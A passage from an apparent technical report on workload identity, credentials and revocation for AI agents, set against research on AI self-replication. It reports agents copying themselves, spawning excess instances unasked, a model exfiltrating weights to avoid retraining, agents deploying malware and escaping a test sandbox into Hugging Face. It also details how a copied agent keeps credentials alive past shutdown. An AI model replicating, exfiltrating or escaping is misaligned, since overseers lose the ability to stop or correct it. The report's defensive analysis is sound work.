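Anthropic has since examined whether small models could run outside data centres. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of its experiments. In the first, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran very slowly, at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second according to *Claude团队又搞事* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that people, not an AI agent, had installed the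 model.

The second experiment used eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. The researchers put a self-copying AI program on one of them and told it to spread to the others. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a comparatively large model, could complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Nolan reports that Anthropic expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 before 2027, based on how fast small models had been improving.

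Critics had good reasons to question what this showed. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' software launched the programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes simplified tests with some security steps removed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger model was distributing a weaker one, as in the Claude and GPT runs at Palisade.

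*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The virus runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it has infected and uses that model to work out how to infect more.

### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

In most of these tests, the researchers told the agent to copy itself, so the results measure ability. There is less evidence on whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, even though their ability to do so had risen sharply.

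Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being asked. They put agents based on 21 models into a Kubernetes cluster and let them change how many instances of a service were running. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations, with instructions that didn't mention copying. In the first, demand on the agent's service rose, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automated process kept shutting instances down, and the agent had to keep its service available.

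Starting another instance is a normal response to both problems, so the researchers also counted how often an agent started more than the task required. How often a model did this in one situation was evidently a poor guide to what it would do in another. When demand rose, Qwen2.5-72B started too many instances in every trial and created 66 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and created 20. When the agent's own service was under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none.

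In a variant of the first task, the instructions forbade the agent to consume cluster resources, with mixed results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped creating instances altogether, and o4-mini created them in 20% of trials instead of 90%. But the paper's results table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still created instances in every trial, and one version of Qwen3-32B did in 90%.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the second situation as a test of self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the agents were clumsily following orders to keep a service running. The explanation matters little to whoever is responsible for the cluster, because the extra instances exist either way. The proprietary models in this study ran on their providers' servers, so their extra instances in the cluster were copies of the harness only. Deployment A has the same arrangement.

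Other experiments have placed models in unusual circumstances designed to provoke copying. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovered a plan to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

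Conflicting tasks can also lead agents to create software that spreads. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model had to convert the same program into different programming languages. They ended up using self-replicating malware against one another, although the researchers had given them only a programming job. The malware copied itself, not the model. Unwanted access has also occurred outside simulations, in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face.

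### Replication as a threshold for safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both relaxed their policies on models that can replicate themselves, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, initially listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. In 2024, version 2.0 made replication a "checkpoint" that did not in itself require ASL-3, and in 2026, version 3.0 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from its tracked abilities to a research category, so it can no longer hold up a release.

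That was the position in May 2026. OpenAI still has a threshold for the break-in stage. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for its forthcoming Astra model.

Under these policies, a finding that a model can replicate would not by itself have stopped its release. A company that uses these models therefore should not treat a release as evidence that the developer found the model unable to replicate, though the developer may well have tested for it.

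### What to assume for deployments A and B

For deployment A, the coding agent with a hosted model, the company should assume that the agent can start as many more instances as its cluster permissions allow. The company should expect the agent to sometimes start too many, even without an attacker or an instruction to copy itself. It should also assume that the agent can install its harness on any machine it can log in to, and that a strong model can get into a poorly protected machine without being given a login.

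A hosted agent cannot take its own model's weights, but this offers only limited protection. The Claude and GPT runs at Palisade show that such an agent can install an open-weight model on another machine. Together with the original harness and memory, that model would make a weaker agent that no longer depended on the provider. Closing the company's account with the provider would then stop only the original agent.

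For deployment B, the operator should assume that the agent can make a complete working copy of itself, probably within an hour or so, once it has access to another machine with a suitable GPU. The operator should not count on the model to refuse. Monitoring the virtual machine for large outgoing transfers may also miss the copying, because the weights are public and the new machine can download them directly. Only the harness, the memory and any credentials have to leave the original machine, and these may be small enough to pass unnoticed.

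None of these tests had defenders trying to find and remove the copies, so they provide little basis for estimating how long a copy would survive in a well-monitored network. An identity scheme still has to account for a copy that survives long enough to request a credential or use one it brought along.

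## Who receives the identity: child processes, sub-agents and replicas

When an AI agent starts a copy of itself inside its own cluster, SPIRE may issue the copy a valid credential, so the agent may not need to steal one. The same applies to a helper script, a sub-agent in a new container, or an extra instance that Kubernetes starts when demand rises. Whether a process receives the identity depends on what the administrator wrote in the registration entry and what the node agent can find out about the process.

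### One registration entry

Suppose the company in deployment A registers its coding agent with two selectors, the namespace "dev" and the service account "coding-agent". Unit 42 gives a similar entry as an example and explains that it covers any pod with the listed namespace and service account. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and consists of one or more containers that run together on one machine.

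A process qualifies if it has every property that the entry lists as a selector. In Unit 42's example, the node agent finds 19 properties, including the pod's name, the machine's name, the hash of the container image and the user ID. The coding agent's entry lists only two, so the other 17 can have any value.

Under this rule, every process in the pod qualifies, because the namespace and service account belong to the pod. That includes the harness, any command the harness runs, and a test script the agent just wrote. If Kubernetes runs four replicas (identical copies of the pod), all four qualify. So does a sub-agent in a new pod under the same service account, even if that pod contains entirely different software.

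The node agent compares each process with the entries separately, so an administrator also cannot write a rule that limits an identity to a single running process or withholds it from processes the AI agent started.

A service cannot tell how many processes share an identity by comparing the credentials it receives. The node agent creates one key pair for each entry and stores its certificate. Every matching process on that machine gets the same certificate and private key, while a node agent on another machine creates a different key for the same name. Counting the keys behind "coding-agent" would therefore give a rough count of machines, but not the number of processes using each key.

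### Narrower selectors

An administrator can add selectors to the entry. The table shows what would still qualify if the company added the container image's hash, and then also the pod's ID, which is unique to each pod.

| Who asks | Namespace and service account | With image hash | With image hash and pod ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness in its original pod | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A script the agent wrote and ran in the same container | Yes | Yes | Yes |
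| A sub-agent that is a second conversation in the same harness | Uses the harness's identity | Uses the harness's identity | Uses the harness's identity |
| A replica from the same image | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new pod with other software, under the same account | Yes | No | No |
| The original harness after its instructions change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking the image hash excludes pods that run other images, but a process inside the container may not have come from the image. If the agent writes a new script and runs it there, the script qualifies for the identity because the container has the right hash.

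Requiring a specific pod ID excludes replicas. However, Kubernetes assigns a new ID whenever it creates a pod, so a person or program has to write a new entry each time.

The user and group numbers are the only attributes in Unit 42's example that can differ between two processes in the same container, which makes them particularly useful for agents. If the harness runs as one user and the agent's commands run as another, an entry that requires the harness's user number will exclude the commands, as long as they cannot switch users or gain root.

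None of these selectors describes what the agent is supposed to do. If a company includes the system prompt in the image, the hash covers that text, but not the task, the documents the agent reads or the notes it stores, which all come later. An agent fixing a bug has the same 19 properties as one following instructions hidden in a bug report. In Red Hat's demonstration, "summarizer-hr" and "summarizer-tech" run from one image, so an image hash could not distinguish them.

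All selectors also depend on the machine being uncompromised. Unit 42's tests showed that whoever has full control of a machine can obtain every identity scoped to it. An intruder would then be using legitimate credentials, which would look normal in other services' access logs. A node agent only has the identities registered for its own machine, so a company can limit the damage by keeping its coding agent off the machines that run the payments service.

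### Which identity a sub-agent should have

Suppose a developer named Maria asks the coding agent to upgrade a library. The agent starts a sub-agent to run the tests, and the sub-agent deletes a branch that other people were using. The sub-agent's identity determines what Maria's colleagues see in the repository's log.

Letting a sub-agent inherit its parent's identity takes no work, because a child process in the same container usually matches the parent's entry already. If the sub-agent is only a second conversation in the harness, the node agent cannot give it any other identity. Tasks also rarely fail for lack of permission. But a sub-agent that only needs to run tests can then do everything its parent can. If a branch is deleted, the log shows only that "coding-agent" did it, not whether it was the parent, the sub-agent or a stray script, and suspending the identity stops all of them.

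The company could instead have registered a separate identity, "test-runner", that could read the repository but not change it. The deletion would then have failed. Even if someone had granted too much access by mistake, the log would have recorded the deletion under that identity, and the company could have suspended the test runner while the parent kept working.

Separate identities suit sub-agents whose types the company knows in advance. If an agent invents new kinds of helper as it works, those helpers will have no entries, and if the company let the agent write the entries itself, the agent would in effect be issuing identities. The log also has a different gap here, because "test-runner deleted the branch" leaves out both Maria and the agent that gave the order. If several agents use test runners, an investigator has to match times against Kubernetes' own records to work out which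 agent gave the order.

Delegating limited authority to the sub-agent can fill part of that gap. The sub-agent authenticates under its own name and also presents a token that shows whose authority it is using and what it may do. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with OAuth, the widely used standard for delegated access. The token identifies the agent in one field and the user in another, and the receiving service must take both into account. An agent can also exchange a token for a narrower one, such as a "transaction token", which applies to one transaction and stops working if somebody changes details like the payment amount.

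With delegation, the log could show that test-runner tried to delete a branch on Maria's behalf and that the repository rejected the attempt. But it is difficult to decide what "run the tests" should allow. Kasselman and colleagues expect a task to be translated into permissions during a planning step, but they leave the method out of scope. If the parent agent does this planning, a mistaken or manipulated parent may ask for more permissions than the task needs, though never for more than Maria granted.

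The log can still be incomplete or wrong. The two fields identify the test runner and Maria, so the coding agent between them is missing unless the token's issuer adds it. If a tool forwards the token it received instead of exchanging it for one of its own, the service at the end will record the agent as the caller instead of the tool. Kasselman and colleagues call this forwarding an anti-pattern.

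Delegation works best when the sub-agent has its own identity. Otherwise, the agent field contains the parent's name, and the log is hardly better than it would be with inheritance.

### The case for treating agents as workloads

Many identity engineers do not think agents need a new kind of identity. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, define an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and tools until it reaches a stopping condition. Like any other workload, it needs a name, a credential that proves the name, and rules about what it may do. The engineers worry that separate schemes for agents will duplicate existing work and produce incompatible systems.

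The proposed alternative, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a model built from existing standards. Its bottom layer is the identifier, and the layers above it cover credentials, how they are issued, authentication, authorization and monitoring. Each agent has exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID and stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists.

The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the model. In the programme for SPIFFE's *Community Day 2026*, Kasselman argues that agents need verifiable, short-lived credentials tied to where the agents run, because they start on demand, act for users and other agents, and choose their tools and data as they run. He considers SPIFFE well suited to this problem.

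A supporter of this view can accept that a SPIFFE ID does not show what an agent is doing. According to another talk in the same programme, SPIFFE "deliberately stops at authentication" and leaves other systems to decide what a workload may do. In AIMS, authorization and monitoring deal with unpredictable behaviour, and operators should be able to reconstruct an agent's whole task chain, including delegated authority and intermediate calls.

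AIMS also allows stronger checks than SPIRE's usual selectors. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer may examine hardware evidence, the software's origin or the state of its configuration. For example, a company could refuse a credential if the hash of the system prompt had changed. The July 2026 draft does not require any particular check.

It requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing them. This is hard in deployment A because the model chooses the commands that the harness runs, and any command in a matching container can qualify for the harness's identity. To meet the requirement, the company has to run those commands somewhere they do not match the entry.

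### Different agents under the same name

AIMS requires one identifier for each agent but does not specify whether four replicas count as one agent or four. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from the networking company Solo.io, argues that they count as four. It objects to the common Kubernetes practice of giving every replica under a service account the same identity, not to the SPIFFE standard.

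The post describes a hypothetical trading agent with four replicas. One of them starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., within its permissions and with valid keys, while the other three behave differently because each has built up its own context. The auditors want to know which replica made the trades, but all four share the same identity. The post proposes adding an instance number to each SPIFFE ID.

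The example is hypothetical and assumes that the replicas have separate memories. If they started every task from the same prompt and kept nothing afterwards, an investigator would learn more from the request number than from the replica number. But coding agents often keep notes between tasks, so the objection applies to many real deployments.

This objection is more about auditing than access. All four replicas are supposed to trade, so a shared name is enough for deciding whether to let them. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents. A company that wants to control access may need only a few broad names, while one that wants to investigate accidents needs to distinguish instances or even conversations.

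The Solo.io post acknowledges that its proposal makes access policies hard to write, because identities appear on the fly. One way around this is to base permissions on a broad name and put the finer detail in the log. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates this on Amazon's cloud for agents that run on engineers' laptops. Its log records contain a shared role and, in separate fields, the user, the agent product, the agent session and the laptop's serial number. An administrator can write a single policy for the role and still trace a deleted file to the conversation that led to its deletion.

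Steele calls his method of detecting agents "best-effort" and intends it for improving operations, not for enforcing restrictions. These records should therefore be good for explaining accidents, but they are weaker evidence when an agent may have been trying to hide its actions.

### A fresh identity for each task

Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, another blog post, goes further and proposes giving an agent a new identity for every task. A central service, the orchestrator, checks the agent, attaches the user's authorisation and issues an identity that expires when the task ends. In the post's sample policy, an agent acting for one user may sign documents and read a calendar for 30 minutes. No task inherits an identity from another, so the agent cannot accumulate permissions.

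The post supports this with an attack that researchers at Tel Aviv University demonstrated on Google's Gemini. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry stayed in the assistant's memory and took effect days later, in an unrelated conversation. But a new credential does not clear the agent's memory, so if its notes carry over, the hidden instructions do too, and they take effect under the new identity. The log may be harder to follow, since the agent read the calendar entry under one identity and did the damage under another. The post also calls for isolation between sessions, which would stop the attack.

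SpruceID, a digital identity company, has instead proposed to NIST that an agent have a lasting identity, with short-lived permissions limited to a task. The calendar entry and the later damage would then appear under the same name in the log, and permissions still wouldn't build up. This seems better for any agent that remembers things between tasks. Per-task identities suit agents that start with an empty memory and disappear after the task, as many sub-agents do.

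Fresh identities also make the issuer more critical. Mark Novak, commenting on the Unmitigated Risk post, points out that each new credential with its own key needs certifying, so the certifying service would probably need "six-nines reliability" (99.9999% availability, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year). When certificates last an hour, most workloads can keep running through a ten-minute outage on their existing ones. With an identity for each task, every task that starts during the outage has to wait.

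### What NIST asks for

In *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, NIST asks organisations to give agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It objects to credential sharing "between humans or agents" because this creates gaps in accountability. On a strict reading, that rules out inheriting credentials, since a sub-agent that uses its parent's credential is sharing it. NIST does not discuss whether a second conversation in the same harness counts as another agent.

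The post also warns that many organisations give short-lived agents credentials and permissions that outlast them. It criticises running agents under a person's local account, a common arrangement on developers' laptops, because the agent can then impersonate that person and use all of their access. For companies, it recommends starting with SPIFFE and OAuth, with newer standards such as WIMSE adding to them. NIST agrees with the AIMS engineers about which tools to use, but its call for unique identifiers would be hard to reconcile with a single name for everything under a service account.

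These are recommendations, and much remains open. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, how to handle delegation, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. They also ask how to keep tamper-proof logs that lead back to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

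The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) warned that identity becomes unclear when an agent starts sub-agents. It also warned that there is no standard way to distinguish agents that use the same model in different contexts.

NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. Its series of posts continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project will focus on agents inside companies and will not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it may offer little help with a copy that has left the company's machines.

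### Deployments A and B

In deployment A, an entry with only a namespace and a service account does not tie authority to one known agent. A service that sees the name "coding-agent" can conclude little more than that the request came from something running under that account.

The company can narrow this considerably with tools it already has. It should add the image hash and the harness's user ID to the entry, and run the agent's commands in a separate pod that has no entry. Each regular type of sub-agent should have its own service account, in a namespace apart from the parent's, so that permission to start sub-agents does not let the agent start another pod that matches its own entry. SPIRE cannot limit the number of instances, but Kubernetes can cap the number of pods in a namespace. A cap is worth setting because agents in the tests by Zhang and colleagues sometimes started more instances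 than they needed.

For auditing, requests should carry a token that names the user and the session. If sub-agents are only conversations inside the harness, the harness has to record which sub-agent made each request, and the company has to trust that record. With all of this in place, the identity would belong to a known harness program with known permissions. Replicas would still share that identity unless the company registered each pod separately, and attestation would still not check the instructions the agent was following.

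Deployment B has the same difficulty inside the confidential virtual machine. The hardware report describes the software loaded there as a whole, so services that release keys to the machine cannot tell which process or sub-agent is using them. A second virtual machine with the same measurements can qualify for the same keys. Measuring the weights and starting instructions, as Omega does, at least covers more of the agent than an image hash can. The operator should treat everything inside one virtual machine as one agent with one set of permissions, and should give any sub-agent that needs less access its own virtual machine with different measurements.

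## What happens to a credential after it is issued

Suppose SPIRE has issued the "coding-agent" identity only to the process the company intended. The node agent made that decision on one machine at one moment, but services on other machines may accept the credential for some time afterwards. If the AI agent copies itself or moves, the credential may still work away from the workload it was issued to, depending mainly on what those services require the presenter to prove. If it works elsewhere, expiry and revocation determine for how long.

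### What a copy of the agent's files contains

Imagine that everything the coding agent's harness stores, on disk or in memory, ends up on a rented server outside the cluster.

A copy of the agent can immediately use any bearer token among those files. SPIFFE's bearer tokens are valid only for the recipients they name, which prevents some misuse. SPIFFE strongly recommends naming only one, because a build system that received a token also valid for the code repository could forward it there and impersonate the agent. But the copy can still present the token to the named recipient. It can also use an API key, which often has no expiry time.

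A key-bound token requires more. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one way to bind an OAuth token to a key (RFC 9449):

1. The client, which here is the harness, creates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private key.
2. The authorisation server issues a token tied to that public key.
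3. For every later request, the client signs a new proof. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, compares the proof with the actual request, and confirms that the token and the proof refer to the same key.

Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key. A dishonest service that receives the token cannot reuse it elsewhere either, because each proof is valid for only one address. But the proof does not cover the body of the request, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering in transit.

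*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705) binds the token to the certificate that the client uses for its connection. The receiving service checks that the token belongs to the connected client. The client therefore needs a new token whenever its certificate changes, which under SPIRE's defaults is about every half hour.

This binding is stricter than the separate certificate and token checks that the document service makes in Red Hat's demonstration. Separate checks stop a thief who has only the token, but another service in the cluster with its own valid certificate might be able to pass both with a stolen token, unless a policy also limits which services may present it.

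The protection from either method depends on where the private key is kept. SPIFFE requires the node agent to give the workload its private key, unencrypted, along with the certificate. The key is then ordinary data in the harness's memory, and some programs also save it to disk. If the copy on the rented server includes the key, it can sign proofs and open connections just as the original can. Binding a token to a software key therefore protects against the loss of the token alone, but not against a copy of everything the harness holds.

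One remedy is to keep the key out of the harness. In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy beside the agent service exchanges the user's token for one that names the agent, so the service's own code doesn't have to. SPIFFE is developing a standard interface that lets a trusted program, called a broker, obtain credentials on a workload's behalf. If a proxy or broker holds the keys and makes the authenticated connections, and the agent cannot read that program's files or memory, a copy of the agent's files contains no key. This also partly meets the requirement in AIMS, the agent identity model described earlier, that the language model have no access to credentials. An intruder with root access to the machine could still read the proxy's memory.

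A security chip offers stronger protection because it can create a private key and sign with it on request without releasing the key. The copy on the rented server might have the certificate and the token, but neither would work there without the chip.

SPIRE's hardware support is mostly for the node agent. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes add-ons that keep the node agent's key in hardware, but workloads still receive their keys as data. A company that wants its AI agent's key to stay in hardware therefore needs something beyond SPIFFE's usual interface. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends hardware-backed keys for AI agents that are both highly capable and able to do serious damage in its 2026 guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*.

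### What a signature establishes

A workload can use a key that cannot leave a chip for somebody else's benefit. Fett and colleagues acknowledge in DPoP that an attacker who can run code inside the client cannot extract a hardware-held key, but can make the client sign requests for as long as it is online, and those requests will work from another device. A valid signature therefore shows that the original workload took part in a request, but not that it acted alone.

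Most discussion of stolen credentials assumes that the rightful holder wants to keep them from others. Fett and colleagues also consider a holder who does not, giving the example of a bank employee trying to get around the bank's audit controls. An agent that helps its own copy is in a similar position. It has a legitimate right to use the key, and the service cannot tell from the signature on whose behalf the agent is using it.

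A signature may also be old. To check that the client can still use the key, the service can send it a nonce, as in remote attestation, and require the next proof to include it. This can add an exchange of messages, but the service can avoid most of these extra exchanges by including the next nonce in each response. The service can also reject a proof it has already accepted, but it must then remember the identifiers of recent proofs. That is awkward when many servers share one address and keep separate records.

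Even with this limit, binding a credential to hardware helps the defender. A copy that has a bearer token or a software key can continue after the company shuts down the original. But if the copy needs signatures from a chip, it depends on the original, so the company can stop both by shutting down the original or cutting off its access to the chip.

### How long a credential lasts elsewhere

Expiry is the main protection for credentials that still work when used from another machine. If someone takes a one-hour certificate at a random moment, it has half an hour left on average and an hour at most. A five-minute token has two and a half minutes left on average and five at most.

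These are SPIRE's current default lifetimes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. But the calculation for the certificate is too optimistic, because by default SPIRE replaces a certificate halfway through its life, so a workload's current certificate is never more than about 30 minutes old. Someone who takes it can use it for another 30 to 60 minutes, or 45 on average.

| Credential | Lifetime | Time left when taken at random | Average |
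|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token, SPIRE's default | 5 minutes | 0 to 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Certificate, if the workload kept it until expiry | 1 hour | 0 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Certificate, SPIRE's default replacement | 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Certificate, lifetime in SPIFFE's sample configuration | 6 hours | 3 to 6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Certificate, shortest lifetime that guarantees a day's outage | 36 hours | 24 to 36 hours | 30 hours |

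The last two rows show why a company should check its own settings. The sample configuration file sets certificate lifetimes to six hours, so an administrator who starts from that file gets a much longer exposure than with the default. SPIRE also has an option that guarantees workloads can survive an identity system outage for at least 24 hours, which requires certificates that last at least 36 hours.

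These two aims conflict because the minimum time a thief can use a stolen certificate is also the longest outage that every workload is sure to survive. An administrator can set the lifetime separately for each registration entry, so the company could give its coding agent ten-minute certificates and keep one-hour certificates for its other services. A thief could then use the agent's stolen certificate for five to ten minutes, but the agent might stop working after a five-minute outage.

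For planning, the maximum time a copied credential could remain valid is a safer figure than the average, because the copying may not happen at a random moment. Services may also accept a credential slightly after it expires, to allow for differences between clocks. SPIFFE allows up to a couple of minutes for its newer key-bound token. Two extra minutes would add 40% to the life of a five-minute token, but only about 3% to that of a one-hour certificate.

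Agents in the Palisade tests took about an hour to copy a model and start it, so a one-hour certificate could expire before a full copy was ready to use it. A copy of just the harness that calls a hosted model would not have this delay.

### Renewal

Expiry stops only a copy that cannot get a new credential. Whether it can depends on how the issuer decides to renew.

In SPIRE, a workload normally keeps a local connection to its node agent open and receives replacement certificates over it. A copy on the rented server has no node agent to connect to, so it cannot renew its certificate. A copy inside the cluster can renew if it matches the registration entry.

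The renewal check covers only the process connected to the node agent. If the original is still running in its pod, it passes whether or not a copy exists elsewhere. If the original shares each new credential with the copy, the copy can keep working indefinitely, even though every credential is short-lived.

An OAuth access token may expire before an agent finishes a long task, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out, so the agent may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If the refresh token is a bearer credential, a copy of the agent can use it to renew access from anywhere, without any check on the machine or the process. Limiting each access token to five minutes then gives little protection. DPoP can bind refresh tokens as well as access tokens to a key, which helps if the key is not among the copied files.

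A company that reviews its agent's credentials should therefore ask how long each one lasts and what the holder needs in order to replace it.

### Revocation

Suppose the company discovers at 2 p.m. that a copy of its coding agent is using the repository from the rented server. The company may first kill the original agent's pod. This ends the original process and its connections, but it does not cancel the copy's certificate, the tokens and passwords the agent obtained with that certificate, or the jobs the agent started on the build server. Kubernetes may also start a replacement pod, which will receive the same identity.

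To withdraw the agent's authority completely, the company has to know which identity the agent used, which credentials other issuers granted based on that identity, and which sessions are still open. Open sessions are easy to overlook because a service that checks a certificate only when a connection opens may leave that connection open after the certificate expires.

The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance requires organisations that retire an agent to revoke its identity and tokens, erase its private keys, and revoke any rights it passed on to others. To make this possible, the guidance recommends logging each time an issuer grants a credential or an agent delegates its authority, with an identifier that links all the events in one workflow. Without these records, an organisation would have to treat every secret the agent could read as compromised and replace it.

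SPIRE has several controls for withdrawing an identity, but they are fairly blunt:

- **Deleting the registration entry** stops renewal for every workload that depends on it, including innocent replicas. This takes effect quickly, because by default the server reloads its entries every five seconds and each node agent contacts the server every five seconds. It does not cancel certificates that workloads already have.
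- **Banning a node agent** prevents a whole machine from rejoining. Evicting it is weaker, because an evicted node agent may be able to prove its identity again and return.
- **Revoking a signing key** invalidates everything signed with it. An administrator first has to bring a new key into use, and any workload that has not yet received a new certificate will lose access.

SPIFFE lists no command for revoking one workload's certificate. When an administrator withdraws an identity, the node agent informs the workloads connected to it, which under the standard should stop using the old certificate. This works for software on the original's machine that follows the standard. A copy on the rented server does not receive the message, and could ignore it if it did.

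Of these controls, only revoking a signing key can cut off the copy before its certificate expires. But a partner company that accepts the same identities may download the list of trusted keys only every few minutes, and its services will keep accepting the old certificates until the next download.

Other identity systems can revoke a single certificate. Revocation leaves the certificate itself unchanged, as APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains. It only adds an entry to a separate signed list, so a service that does not check the list will still accept the certificate. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations*, the documentation for a commercial product that issues SPIFFE certificates, describes how Teleport distributes such lists to workloads. It adds that receiving services must explicitly support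 the lists, which some do not, and that short certificate lifetimes usually make revocation unnecessary.

That last point is reasonable for ordinary software, where an hour's exposure after a rare theft may be acceptable. It is less convincing for an agent, which can do a lot in an hour and may use that time to obtain longer-lived credentials.

Revoking one instance's access also assumes that each instance has its own credential. SPIFFE's newer key-bound token can carry a unique identifier, which an organisation could use to revoke that token alone, but SPIFFE does not define a way to tell other services about the revocation. Instances on one machine may also share a token, just as they share a certificate, and revoking the copy's token would then cut off all of them.

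### Checking at every request

A company that does not want to wait for a credential to expire can have services check each request against current information. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance recommends that a gateway, a program through which all the agent's requests pass, check every request against the agent's identity and the user's permissions, and look for unusual behaviour. It also recommends a central revocation service that announces changes, so that other programs can stop accepting a token as soon as someone revokes it.

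Such a check can shorten the delay from an hour to a few seconds. It can also withdraw part of an agent's access, for example by letting the agent read the repository but not change it. However, a person or system still has to notice a problem. If the copy behaves like the original and the identity is in good standing, every check will succeed.

These checks add delay and require another system that has to work all the time. Services can reduce the load by storing each answer briefly. If a service stores answers for 30 seconds, an agent that calls it once a second causes two checks a minute instead of 60, but a revoked credential may keep working for up to 30 seconds.

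The company also has to decide what happens when the checking system fails. The Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways for highly capable agents to refuse requests in that case and to have a fallback ready, such as asking a person to approve each action or stopping the agent. Letting requests through instead would remove the protection during any outage, including one an attacker caused.

Like Oswal and Cadeddu's kill switch, a gateway has no effect on services that accept the credential directly. Closing those direct routes probably helps more than making the gateway's rules more elaborate.

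### Deployments A and B

In deployment A, SPIRE's default settings do not prevent a credential from being used outside the workload it was issued to. A copy that has the harness's certificate and private key can act as "coding-agent" for 30 to 60 minutes from any machine that can reach the company's services. That limit applies only to credentials SPIRE issued. The API key for the model provider, any OAuth refresh token and any stored passwords may work for months, so the copy can keep some access until the last of them stops working.

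The company should first list those credentials and remove the ones that do not expire. It should then move the remaining keys into a proxy that the agent can use but not read, and use key-bound tokens where the repository and build system support them. A check at every request is justified for actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing the main branch, but hardly needed for reading public documentation.

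With those changes, a copy of the agent's files would contain no working credential. The original could still send requests through the proxy for a copy, but the company could end this by deleting the registration entry, stopping the original and closing the proxy's open sessions.

Deployment B has a better starting point because the hardware can tie a key to the software the operator approved. In the pattern the Coalition for Secure AI describes, the trusted execution environment creates the key pair internally and produces a report that links the key to the measurements. An attestation service checks the report and issues a short-lived credential. A copy on another machine cannot use that credential without the private key.

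A confidential virtual machine protects the key from the host computer but not from programs inside the virtual machine, including the agent. If the harness can read the key, the agent can send it elsewhere like any other data. The operator should therefore keep the key in a separate component, such as a security chip or a second confidential virtual machine, that signs for the harness without revealing the key.

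The decryption keys that other services release to deployment B are harder to control because no one can enforce an expiry date on them. Whoever has such a key can decrypt any data encrypted with it, and shutting down the virtual machine prevents only future releases. The operator can re-encrypt the data under a new key, but this will not recover anything a copy has already read. For the most sensitive data, it is safer for the service to keep the key and decrypt only the records each task needs.

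## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so we can compare the seven assumptions with a real intrusion.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI explains in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then reached Hugging Face's production servers, working partly from a third party's machine and using credentials they had found and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

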